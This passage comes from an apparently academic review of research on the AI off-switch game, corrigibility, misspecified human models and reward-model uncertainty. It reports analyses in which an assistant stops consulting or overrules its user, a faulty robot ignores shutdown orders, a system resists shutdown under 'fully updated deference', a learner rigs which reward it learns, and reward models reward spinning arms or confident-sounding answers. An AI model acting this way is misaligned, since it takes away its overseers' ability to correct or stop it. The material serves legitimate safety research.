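Even a small inconvenience to the user soon outweighs these benefits of asking. Suppose the effort of reading a draft reduces its value to her by 0.01, a hundredth of what an average draft is worth. Showing it to her is then worthwhile only while σ is above about 0.58. If σ starts at 1, two observations of U, each with a random error of one unit, bring it below that level. The assistant then stops asking, although it still assigns a 4% probability to the draft doing harm.

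This is the right decision if σ is right. But if the assistant believes σ is 0.5 when the evidence supports a σ of 1, it estimates the value of asking at 0.0042 instead of 0.083. Being overconfident by a factor of two makes it underestimate the value of asking by a factor of about twenty.

### When the person makes mistakes

Nobody is perfectly rational, and sometimes a robot clearly shouldn't defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. For a noisily rational human and a normally distributed belief, they prove that

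Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

A correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The last term is the value that corrections would lose if they were random. The term before it is the benefit of the person's judgement, which grows with the robot's uncertainty and with π′, the rate at which her approval becomes more likely as the action gets better.

Suppose σ and μ both equal 1. With β at 0.25, the user approves a draft worth one unit 98% of the time, and Δ is 0.059 instead of 0.083. With β at 1, she overrules the assistant 30% of the time, often wrongly, and Δ is −0.125, so the assistant does better by sending the draft without showing it to her. Even with the more careful user, whose β is 0.25, Δ falls to about −0.02 once the assistant has learned enough to bring σ down to 0.5, so it again does better by not consulting her.

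If σ is zero, the robot never has a reason to consult someone who makes mistakes. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, prove this for a robot that first learns from the human's comparisons between options. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only the single best-fitting reward function, as the standard reward model in RLHF does, never deferred. Robots that approximated the full posterior sometimes deferred, and the choice of approximation made little difference.

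A noisily rational person errs mostly when little is at stake. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers errors that are equally likely at any stakes, for example because the person lies, deceives herself, or is misheard. An assistant called Rob may book a hotel for Alice, and it believes that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because she approves 90% of the time and those bookings are worth 45 on average. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth

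0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%. For any error rate above zero, Neth can construct a similar case by making Rob more confident.

Rob would still be willing to hear Alice's answer, but at an error rate of 2% it would book the hotel whatever she said. The theorem that free information never hurts therefore supports listening to people, but not necessarily doing what they decide. Even the case for listening depends on assumptions. Under some decision rules that give extra weight to the worst case, an agent should avoid information because it might mislead. An agent that thinks it might fail to update by Bayes' theorem can also have good reason to refuse free information, and exact updating is often computationally infeasible.

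Neth accepts that, if Rob's prior is reasonable, Rob is right to ignore a person who is more likely to be wrong than Rob is. But the off-switch game was meant to spare developers from having to specify people's values correctly, and a correct prior over those values is presumably just as hard to specify.

### When the assistant knows something the person doesn't

In all these models, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In one of their examples, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, but her assistant doesn't. The assistant has some code and knows whether it is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0, but the user can't tell. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the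 code has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code has an average payoff of -1, and to agree on version 2.0, where the average payoff is 2. The expected payoff is then 1. The assistant does better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. Legacy code then yields 1 on average and modern code yields either 5 or 0, for an overall average of 7/4, which is higher than any other strategy achieves.

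So an assistant can have good reason to act alone even if the user is perfectly rational, asking takes no time or effort, and its model of her is correct. Part of the gain arises because the assistant asks only about modern code, so the user can infer from being asked that the code is modern.

Giving the user more information doesn't always make the assistant ask more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks a user who can see only the first digit of the version number. If she can see the whole number, the assistant's best strategy is to run one of the two kinds of code without asking her, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the assistant send the user limited messages can also reduce deference, but if it can tell her everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss.

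A user who can't see what these assistants observe can't easily tell that they are not overconfident. An assistant that acts alone because it knows the code is safe looks the same to her as one that is wrongly certain.

### Obedience over many rounds

The off-switch game lasts one round, but Milli and colleagues studied a robot that receives a long series of orders. The robot assumes the human values options as a weighted sum of their features and estimates the weights from her orders. In each round it does whatever scores best on its current estimate, even if she ordered something else. Milli and colleagues proved that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. If she isn't, a robot with a correct model can do better by sometimes disobeying than by always obeying.

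The robot becomes less obedient as it learns. In simulations with ten options and ten features, it followed most orders at first but eventually only those that were best for the human. It gained more in the long run from disobeying people who chose badly, but those gains took longer to appear because bad choices are weaker evidence of what someone wants.

The results change if the robot has the wrong list of features. A robot whose list omitted some of the features the human cared about was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Suppose a user cares about a draft's warmth, its length and who receives a copy, but her assistant considers only warmth and length. When she picks a draft because of its recipients, the assistant may attribute her choice to carelessness and override it. A robot whose list included irrelevant features was more obedient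 than it would have been with the correct list, and it still reached the maximum gain eventually.

Milli and colleagues propose testing for missing features with a robot that fits its feature weights to the orders alone, without a prior. After a single order, this robot will agree with the order if any weights would make the ordered option the best. For example, suppose a user must choose between a short, a medium and a long draft that are otherwise alike, and the assistant gives length a single positive or negative weight. No such weight makes the medium draft the best, so if the user orders it, the model is missing something.

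The robot obeys every order for an initial period and checks how often it would have agreed with an order if that order had been its first. If the rate is well below 100%, it stays obedient permanently. With an initial period of ten orders, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and equally well when none were missing.

### A sign error and a shutdown button

The test can detect only errors that make orders look strange. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that mistakenly treats two different actions as the same. The human always orders the better action, and the robot predicts her orders perfectly. After the initial period, the robot takes over and always performs the worse action. If the better action was shutting down, the robot will ignore every later instruction to shut down.

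Carey also constructs a game in which uncertainty about values provides no protection. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Only the human knows θ, and the robot tries to infer it from her orders. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has changed the minus sign to a plus. The faulty robot believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, and since both are more than 1, it takes the risky action whatever she orders.

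In 5% of cases the sign is wrong and θ is 1, so she loses 50. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the expected value is

0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05

The faulty robot is as uncertain about θ as the sound one, but no value of θ would change its decision. A shutdown button doesn't help, because the robot treats the instruction to shut down as more evidence about θ.

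Carey then considers a robot hard-coded to shut down whenever the human tells it to. The human can now order the safe action, which a sound robot will take, and shut the robot down if it takes the risky one. This yields 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an expected value of 0.9.

The repair works only while the robot can't avoid the button. If the faulty robot can reach the risky outcome without passing through a situation where the button works, it does so, and the expected value is negative again. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes even the sound robot shut down, so it produces nothing. Giving it exactly what it expects to lose by shutting down works if avoiding the button leaves the robot worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a slight benefit. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be a small module that developers can verify separately,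 and that the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove it.

### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the human can inform the robot only by using the switch. If the robot had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed from them, and then decide for itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has developed this into a general objection called the *problem of fully updated deference*.

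According to the objection, an uncertain system defers because people know something about its goal that it doesn't. But instead of letting them shut it down, it would do better to stay on, learn what they know, and pursue the goal itself. Once it expects to learn nothing more, it will maximise the average of the reward functions it still considers possible, as if that average had been its fixed goal from the start. A system that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown even before it has finished learning.

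Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a system that believes people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour. Its makers try to shut it down and point out that it doesn't know which colour they like. It asks them, they say red, and it goes ahead with red paperclips. Like Carey's faulty robot, the system is uncertain about the wrong thing, because it doubts which colour people want but not whether they want the paperclips.

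The post also includes a reply to Yudkowsky from Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper. Russell argues that the system would keep asking permission as long as it was unsure what people would decide. Staying on to gather information is itself an action, so the system should ask about that too unless it is guaranteed to be harmless. The system could become certain that people want paperclips only if its prior gave every other possibility zero probability, in which case Russell would blame the prior. He adds that if the prior excluded people's exact values but included something 0.1% different, people would probably still be much better off than without the system's help.

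Yudkowsky answers that the system stops learning when it expects no further evidence to resolve its remaining doubts, so it doesn't have to become certain first. He believes that under any learning rule anyone can currently state, the average of the remaining reward functions would then be far from what people value. A rule that got people's values right would produce a system that nobody needed to correct. But this would not show that uncertainty makes a system correctable, and if the rule contained a single mistake, the system would not let anyone fix it.

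Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has responded to the view that the real difficulty is the prior. He argues that many people want a correctable system because they don't expect to find a prior, or a model of human error, that leads to the right values in the limit. Setting the prior aside as a separate problem therefore gives up the benefit they wanted from correctability. Christiano grants that uncertainty could still help if that limit is far off, or if the study of human cognition keeps pace with AI. But he doubts that uncertainty guards against the worst outcomes, since realistic uncertainty about what people want would hardly include whether they want to be killed.

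According to Astral Codex Ten, Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about whether a system could end up with a wrong model of human values that nothing can correct. Russell's argument holds if this can't happen, and Yudkowsky's holds if it can. Berk's theorem and the proofs about identifiability show that it can. These results don't establish how far the final model would be from the truth, which Russell and Yudkowsky also disagree about.

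The formula for Δ adds a condition to Russell's claim that uncertainty keeps a system asking, which is that the person's decision must be able to help resolve the remaining uncertainty. Suppose a curt email might offend a client, and the assistant believes that the user can't predict this any better than it can. If she is as likely to approve emails that would offend as emails that wouldn't, her approval gives the assistant no information about the risk, so it gains nothing by asking, even if it stays uncertain forever.

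### Learners that influence what they learn

A system that stays on to gather information also has some control over what it finds. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent says. A banker's rewards are easier for the child to obtain. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can get the answer with the easier rewards by asking the mother.

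They call such a process *riggable*, meaning the learner's actions change the reward function it can expect to end up with. The email assistant's learning process could be riggable too. Suppose that when the user is about to leave the office, she approves nine drafts in ten, whatever she cares about. If the assistant triples its odds that she cares only about speed after every approval, regardless of the time, it can move itself towards that conclusion by showing her drafts at the end of the day. It has an incentive to do this if it expects a user who cares only about speed to be easier to please.

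A stronger requirement is that the process be *uninfluenceable*, meaning that facts about the world settle the reward function and the learner's actions only reveal those facts. If the parents always agree, the child's process is uninfluenceable, because asking either of them reveals their shared view. Bayesian learning with a correct human model is also uninfluenceable. With such a model, the assistant would know that approvals at the end of the day are no evidence of what the user cares about, so it would not change its odds in response to them.

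Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse isn't always true. In one example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Each reward function has a 50% chance whatever the agent does, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will still swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. With a riggable process, the learner may even accept a certain loss under every reward function it is considering, just to influence which one it ends up with.

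How often a system asks people for input is a poor guide to how much control they have, because it may ask constantly and still choose the person, wording or moment that will produce the answer it prefers. Armstrong and colleagues propose a method that uses counterfactuals to make any learning process uninfluenceable.

### Keeping uncertainty or deference on purpose

A developer can respond to these problems by giving the learner more hypotheses, and Milli and colleagues' results on extra and missing features support this. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied a robot's uncertainty and found that it produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Uncertainty beyond that point made it more willing to defer but less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. More hypotheses also help only with errors that someone thought to include. Carey points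 out that developers will have to approximate the Bayesian reasoning, and that the approximations can contain their own errors.

Milli and colleagues also suggest a robot that obeys with some probability in each round, whatever it believes. If this probability falls to zero over time, the robot eventually gains the full advantage of acting on its own estimate, but it also loses the protection against a wrong model. A developer could instead keep the probability at, say, 5%, which would give up 5% of that advantage if the model is right and avoid 5% of the losses if it is wrong.

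A person's preferences are *complete* if, for any two options, she either prefers one or considers them equally good. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) examine what happens when someone has to choose between options she can't compare. She may choose one today and the other tomorrow, and a learner that assumes complete preferences will mistake this for irrationality. As the off-switch game shows, a learner that thinks a person is error-prone has less reason to defer to her. Letting her answer "I can't compare these" removes this false evidence that she is error-prone.

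The learner's own estimate can also be incomplete if it tracks several reward functions that may conflict. In their signalling-game paper, Benavoli and colleagues prove that if such a learner is uncertain and the person is rational, no other action is better than deferring on all the reward functions at once. The learner may therefore defer but doesn't have to, since acting at once may be neither better nor worse.

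The remaining proposal makes deference a separate objective that ranks above the task. If obeying a shutdown instruction only adds a fixed bonus to the robot's score, a valuable enough task will outweigh it. Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a *lexicographic* ranking, in which the robot compares options on shutdown first and considers the task only to break ties. The robot prefers to stop when the person says "shut down" and to continue when she says "don't", so it has no standing preference for having the shutdown button pressed or left alone.

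Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an assistant five objectives. In order of priority, they are to wait for approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task. Each has a weight, from α₁ for waiting down to α₅ for the task. If task rewards lie between −B and B, one of the conditions on the weights is

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

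This prevents any gain in truthfulness, reversibility or task reward from making up for acting without approval. Under this and two similar conditions, the best policy in a single round is to wait whenever waiting is possible. The result doesn't depend on how sure the assistant is, how careful the human is, or which of them knows more, so the assistant still has a reason to wait under full updating, private information or an error-prone human. In the off-switch game, any of these can remove that reason.

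The assistant still has to learn the objectives from data. Nayebi proves that the probability that it acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step in a single round is at most C × (e + 4m). Here e is the shortfall from imperfect planning, m is the largest error in the learned total score, and C depends on the weights. With weights of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 1, task rewards between −1 and 1, and a full penalty for any irreversible step, C is 1. If planning is perfect and the learned score is never off by more than 0.01, the bound is 4%. But the total score runs from −27 to 16, so 0.01 is less than a thousandth of the range.

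The theorem for many rounds is much more restrictive. It requires each of three safety margins to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by B. One of the margins is smaller than α₄, while the sum is larger than 4α₄, so γ must be below 1/9. The guarantee therefore covers only assistants that give the next round less than a ninth of the importance of the current one. Nayebi also proves that no program can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate these safety conditions, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

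Reliable deference also makes the outcome depend on the person. Nayebi shows that an assistant can be fully correctable and still do harm on balance. The proof that this assistant does no harm on balance assumes a vigilant human, who stops it whenever she should expect its action to do more harm than good. The user who skims her drafts is not vigilant, since she approves most of the bad ones.

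## Experiments on inferring rewards from simulated and real people

The proofs show that a learner with a wrong model of people can become sure of the wrong values, but they don't show how much harm realistic errors do. To find out, researchers deliberately give a learner a wrong model and compare the reward function it infers with the true one. They need to know the true reward function to make this comparison, so they mostly simulate people on small tasks or ask volunteers to teach a robot arm a goal that the researchers chose.

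### What the person could have done

A person's choice is evidence of what she wants only when compared with the other options she had. These options and the one she chose make up her *choice set*. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes someone who uses a joystick to show a robot arm how to carry coffee. She wants to keep the cup upright, but even her best attempt spills three quarters of the coffee. If the robot assumes she could have carried the cup any way she liked, it concludes that she wanted to spill the coffee.

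They analyse a person who always picks the best option she has. Each option the robot thinks she had rules out the reward functions under which that option would have been better than her choice. A robot that thinks she had options she didn't have may therefore rule out too many reward functions, and at worst become certain of a wrong one. If it instead misses options she did have, it may rule out too few, and at worst learn nothing.

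Jonnavittula and Losey also simulated people with limitations on four tasks. In one task, the person had to guide three cars through obstacles but could steer only one at a time. A robot that assumed people could give any demonstration was more confident than one that knew which demonstrations they could give, and robots that considered only a few alternatives were less confident.

Their own method compares each demonstration only with noisier or simpler versions of itself. They tested it with ten students, who gave a real robot arm three to five demonstrations of each of three tasks. The controls made it impossible to show the desired behaviour. The method estimated the true reward function more accurately than one that assumed the students could give any demonstration, and the robot's behaviour was closer to what the students wanted. But the researchers didn't measure the robot's confidence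 in this study, so the evidence about overconfidence comes only from the proof and the simulations.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, found the opposite pattern. They simulated people who showed a robot a path across a grid containing lava, and classified the robot's errors in two ways. One is whether the person could have chosen the best of all the options that either she or the robot considered. The other is whether the robot's version of her choice set is too small, too large, or wrong in both directions. They tested 24 cases of each class:

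| Could she choose the best option? | Robot's version of her choice set | Robot's confidence | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too small | Usually too high | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too large | Usually too low | −0.04 |
| Yes | Wrong in both directions | Usually too high | −0.001 |
| No | Too large | Usually too low | 0.228 |
| No | Wrong in both directions | No clear pattern | 2.059 |

Regret here is the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the true choice set, so negative regret means the error helped. Median regret was zero in every class, but one case in the last class had a regret of 24.7. In that class, the person's choice can be the worst of the options the robot thinks she had, and the robot then infers roughly the opposite of what she wants.

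Low confidence didn't guarantee a good result either. In another experiment, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, but the robot's model assumed she had also rejected a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The robot was underconfident, and its regret was 0.666.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, whereas Jonnavittula and Losey recommend a small one. A small example shows how either error can make a learner overconfident. An email user is typing on her phone, where she can manage a short or a medium email, and she writes a medium one. Each step up in length is worth one unit more to her if she likes long emails and one unit less if she likes short ones. With even prior odds and β at 1, the assistant's conclusion depends on what it thinks she could have written:

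| Lengths the assistant thinks were possible | Probability that she likes long emails |
|---|---|
| Medium | 50% |
| Short, medium (correct) | 73% |
| Short, medium, long | 50% |
| The same and one longer | 27% |
| The same and two longer | 12% |

Adding one impossible length makes the assistant less confident than it should be, but adding three makes it 88% sure of the wrong account. If she could also have written a long email, 50% confidence would be correct, and an assistant that overlooked this option would be overconfident at 73%. The proof by Jonnavittula and Losey doesn't cover this example because it assumes the person never makes mistakes. So neither a large nor a small choice set is always the cautious assumption.

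### How much a small error matters

The choice set is only one part of a human model. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how error in the whole model affects error in the inferred reward function. Their learner keeps only the best-fitting reward function, so the results concern how accurate the learner is, not how confident it is.

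They first prove a worst case for tasks with a continuous range of actions. For any human model and any set of observed actions, there is a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in KL divergence, but the squared distance between their true reward function and the inferred one is more than half the largest possible.

Suppose the assistant has seen a single email, which the user sent 14.207 seconds after nine o'clock. The proof gives her one quirk, which is that she especially likes to send emails at almost exactly that moment. She rarely sends anything in such a narrow window, so the model describes her almost perfectly. But the only email the assistant has seen falls inside that window, so the assistant can badly misread it.

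They also prove a reassuring result, which requires behaviour to change smoothly with the reward function:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the person and the model

Here c measures how sharply the person's choices distinguish between reward functions. The condition roughly means that once increasing some reward makes an action less attractive, increasing it further never makes the action more attractive. If c is 1 and the average divergence is 0.02, the typical error is at most 0.2.

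The two results are compatible because they treat the data differently. In the worst case, the data are fixed first, and the person is then chosen to have a quirk at exactly those points, although her behaviour would almost never produce such data. The bound averages over the data a person would really produce, and its smoothness condition also rules out the quirk. The bound is also consistent with the earlier proof that tiny errors can reverse a ranking, since a very small change in the reward function can swap two options of nearly equal value.

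In the experiments, the error in the inferred reward shrank steadily as the model of the human improved. Some of the simulated people in grid worlds underestimated a 30% risk of slipping, and others cared too much about immediate rewards. In the video game Lunar Lander, the learner had to infer the location of the landing pad from pilots who misjudged their engines or were still learning to fly.

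Hong and colleagues also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander and trained a network to imitate their combined play. The players often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner started with a model of a nearly optimal pilot. As the researchers mixed more of the imitation into that model, the error in the inferred location fell.

This is encouraging, but a developer usually can't improve a model this way, because they would already need the right model to mix in. If a model contains two errors that partly cancel out, correcting only one could make the inferred reward worse, even though the bound would allow less error once both were fixed. The tasks were also simple, with a single unknown number that the data could identify.

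### Learning people's biases from data

An agent could try to learn a model of the human instead of assuming one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans and then used it to infer what the person wants. They simulated twelve kinds of people moving around 14×14 grids: an optimal planner, five biased ones, and a noisy version of each. One of the biased planners gave in to nearby temptations, and another underestimated risks. They measured how much of the maximum reward a robot obtained by acting on the inferred reward function.

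Networks trained to assume an optimal person obtained 67.0% on average, and those trained to assume a noisily rational one obtained 79.7%. A network that learned the person's biases from 7,000 tasks with known rewards obtained 89.5%. Without any known rewards, a network that started as an optimal planner and then adjusted to the person obtained 86.4%. But a network that learned the planner and the rewards together from scratch obtained only 2.6%. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone can't separate a person's values from her way of planning.

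Shah and colleagues concluded that the inaccuracy of neural planners outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases. When the simulated person was optimal, an exact planning algorithm obtained 98.1% and the network that learned from known rewards obtained 86.9%. But when the same person chose noisily, the exact algorithm obtained 8.7% and the network 91.4%. The exact algorithm averaged 71.9% over all twelve kinds of people, which was less than the network. An exact algorithm that allowed for noise might have narrowed this gap.

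The results also show that a method can predict people well without learning what they want. After the researchers rearranged the walls, the network that learned everything from scratch predicted the optimal person's moves best, with 72.4% correct. The exact algorithm did worst, with 25.7%, although it recovered her rewards almost perfectly. High accuracy is hard to reach because several moves are often equally good. Still, a developer who chose between these methods by predictive accuracy would have picked the one that learned almost nothing about her values.

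### Features mistaken for causes

The same problem arises when people compare pairs of behaviours, as in RLHF. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on more than 52,000 comparisons each. They generated the comparisons from a known reward function, so no real people took part. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true reward:

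| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the reaching task, fast movement happened to correlate with slightly higher reward in the training data, so the reward model learned to favour speed. The robot then folded its arm and spun. In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward moving the spoon further in that direction, and the robot moved it past the mouth towards the back of the person's head.

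The reward model also scored these failures above success. It gave the spinning robot an average score of 45.0 and the robot trained on the true reward 3.4. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of over 41 points means the model predicted with near certainty that a person would prefer the spinning. Its training data contained no such fast spinning, so the data did not justify this certainty. Testing the model on more comparisons like those in its training data would not have revealed the error, but comparisons between spinning and reaching could have.

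Tien and colleagues also found that performance in the reaching task improved almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant features they removed from the model's input. Noise in the comparisons made the robots behave worse but left accuracy on new comparisons high. Some models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. When the reward model for feeding received no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. A robot trained on the true reward without that information succeeded 99.0% of the time, so the failure came from the learned reward.

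### Noticing that no hypothesis fits

A robot can sometimes detect that it has misunderstood a person because none of its hypotheses explains what she did. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) built a robot that estimates how well its best explanations fit and learns less from behaviour it can't explain.

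For example, a person may push the robot's arm to correct it. The robot works out the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features it knows about, such as the arm's height above the table. It then computes

confidence = k / (2λ × (‖actual push‖² − ‖smallest push‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is how much the robot thinks people dislike effort. If someone pushes the arm straight down, the two pushes are similar, and the robot concludes that she wants it lower. If she twists the cup upright and lowers the arm only by accident, much of her effort is wasted as far as the robot can tell. Its confidence is therefore low, and it hardly changes its estimate of what she wants. This resembles tempering with a separate weight for each correction.

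Twelve volunteers each gave a robot arm a single correction. The robot's confidence was significantly higher when its model included the feature the person was correcting than when it didn't (p = 0.0017). Another twelve people gave full demonstrations with a cup of coffee. When Bobu and colleagues asked them to keep the cup away from a laptop, a feature in the robot's model, the robot was confident of the right goal after ten of the twelve demonstrations. When the task was to keep the cup away from the person's own body, a feature the model lacked, the robot gave low confidence to every hypothesis.

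But the method failed for some demonstrations when the person started in a different position. Some ways of avoiding the person's body then also avoided the laptop, and the robot became confident that she wanted to protect the laptop. Like the test for missing features that Milli and colleagues proposed, the method catches only errors that make behaviour look strange. Bobu and colleagues expect errors to be harder to catch with richer sets of hypotheses, because one of the hypotheses will usually fit any single demonstration. The robot would need many varied demonstrations to discover that no hypothesis fits them all.

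### Asking about what the demonstrations left out

A robot may also know about a feature but learn little about how much it matters to the person, because she was attending to something else. If her demonstrations pass the laptop at many distances, she may not care about the laptop, or she may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, treat large variation in a feature as a reason to ask. The robot tells the person which feature it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and requests more demonstrations that take it into account.

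An experiment with twelve people and a real robot arm tested these explanations. Reward scores ran from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best available behaviour. Extra demonstrations raised the score by 0.021 on average when the robot explained what it was unsure about. They lowered it by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it only showed what it had learned so far. These differences are small but statistically significant, and suggest that more demonstrations of the same kind can make a learner slightly worse.

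Merker and colleagues made sure that the robot always named the correct feature, so the study tested the explanations but not the robot's ability to find that feature. They also told participants all four goals and reminded them before each condition. This gave the researchers a known reward to measure against, but people outside a laboratory may be unsure what they want or change their minds once the robot asks.

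A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), deliberately makes the robot less certain. The robot keeps its beliefs about features that people demonstrated well but discards what it inferred about features they neglected. It then asks people to choose between pairs of movements that differ in the neglected features. In simulations with few questions, this did up to 30.8% better than a standard method that starts from everything the robot inferred. Unlike tempering, which weakens all the evidence, this method removes confidence only where the evidence was poor.

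The robot also uses a language model to identify which features are irrelevant to the task, and it starts out believing that people place almost no value on them. When it tells someone which features to focus on, it assumes her answer depends only on those features. So if the language model wrongly labels something she cares about as irrelevant, her answers can't correct the mistake, however many questions the robot asks.

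## Measurements of how confident reward models are

Many of the robots in these experiments tracked their uncertainty about what a person wanted. The reward model that scores a language model's answers in RLHF normally doesn't track its uncertainty, so researchers have added uncertainty estimates and tested how good they are.

### One number per answer

The single score from an ordinary reward model doesn't show whether that score is reliable or a guess, as Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. The difference between two drafts' scores gives an estimated probability that people prefer one to the other, but 50% can mean either that people are evenly split or that the model has learned nothing about drafts of that sort.

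The training labels also leave out how strong each preference is. A rater who slightly prefers draft A and a rater who can't stand draft B both click A. As Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, a 51% preference and a 99% preference end up with the same label. When the rater picks A, training tries to reduce

loss = −log P(A preferred to B)

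This loss keeps falling as A's lead grows, so the label always pushes the model toward a larger lead. With a graded label, the loss would be lowest at a lead of 0.04 points for a label of 51% and 4.6 points for a label of 99%.

Similar comparisons can partly correct this. If raters pick the warmer draft in 51 of 100 similar pairs, the other 49 labels reduce the lead to about 0.04. The model can therefore learn the right percentage for common kinds of comparison. For a rare kind, it may have only one label, with no others to offset it.

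Majority voting makes the labels more one-sided. If each of three raters has a 60% chance of preferring A, the majority will pick A 65% of the time, and a model that fits the majority votes will learn 65%. Hahami and colleagues recommend graded labels, which an AI rater can supply by stating its confidence. They would train on these labels using the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, as the loss. This helps only if the AI rater's stated confidence is accurate.

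### Three meanings of overconfidence

A reward model can be overconfident in its rankings. For example, it may give its preferred response a 90% chance of being better in comparisons that it gets right only 75% of the time. If it does this consistently, halving every score corrects the error. A lead of 2.2 points, which corresponds to 90%, becomes a lead of 1.1 points, which corresponds to 75%.

A reward model can also be highly confident about answers unlike any in its training data. Halving every score doesn't fix this. In the experiment by Tien and colleagues, the spinning robot arm would still have led by over 20 points, and halving would also make the model underconfident about familiar behaviour.

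Finally, a reward model can favour answers that sound confident. This is a fault in what it rewards, separate from how sure it is of its own scores. Leng, Huang and colleagues tested for this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), using answers from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. They made two copies of each answer and added a line to each, stating a confidence of 7 to 10 out of 10 in one and 0 to 3 in the other. Both reward models they examined consistently preferred the copy with the higher number, whether the answer was good or bad.

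Leng and colleagues suggest that this bias explains why language models state higher confidence after RLHF. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a similar bias against expressions of uncertainty. Every reward model tested significantly preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, and accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was hedged.

A better-calibrated reward model might still favour confident-sounding answers. If human raters prefer those answers, a model that predicts their choices perfectly will score them higher. Leng and colleagues instead trained a reward model to score good answers higher when they stated high confidence, and bad answers higher when they stated low confidence. Given two versions of a bad answer, the trained model then favoured the less confident one.

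### Ways of estimating uncertainty

*RewardUQ* compares four methods that give each answer a score r and an uncertainty u. Together these make an interval,

r ± k × u

where the developer chooses k.

The first method is an *ensemble*, a group of models that learn the same task separately. A fixed language model turns each answer into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, and 20 small networks, each starting from different random weights, learn to convert the embedding into a score. The average of their scores is r and the standard deviation is u, so the interval is wide where the networks disagree.

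Two penalties during training make this disagreement a better measure of uncertainty. One keeps each network near its random starting point, which preserves variety among the networks. The other keeps the scores near zero. Without this second penalty, one network might score two drafts 1 and 3 while another scored them 11 and 13. Both would make the same prediction about which draft people prefer, but the gap between the networks' scores would look like uncertainty.

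The models in an *adapter ensemble* start to differ before the scoring layer. Each has its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the language model's layers process an answer. *RewardUQ* trains eight adapters, each with its own scoring layer, and again uses the average and standard deviation of their scores.

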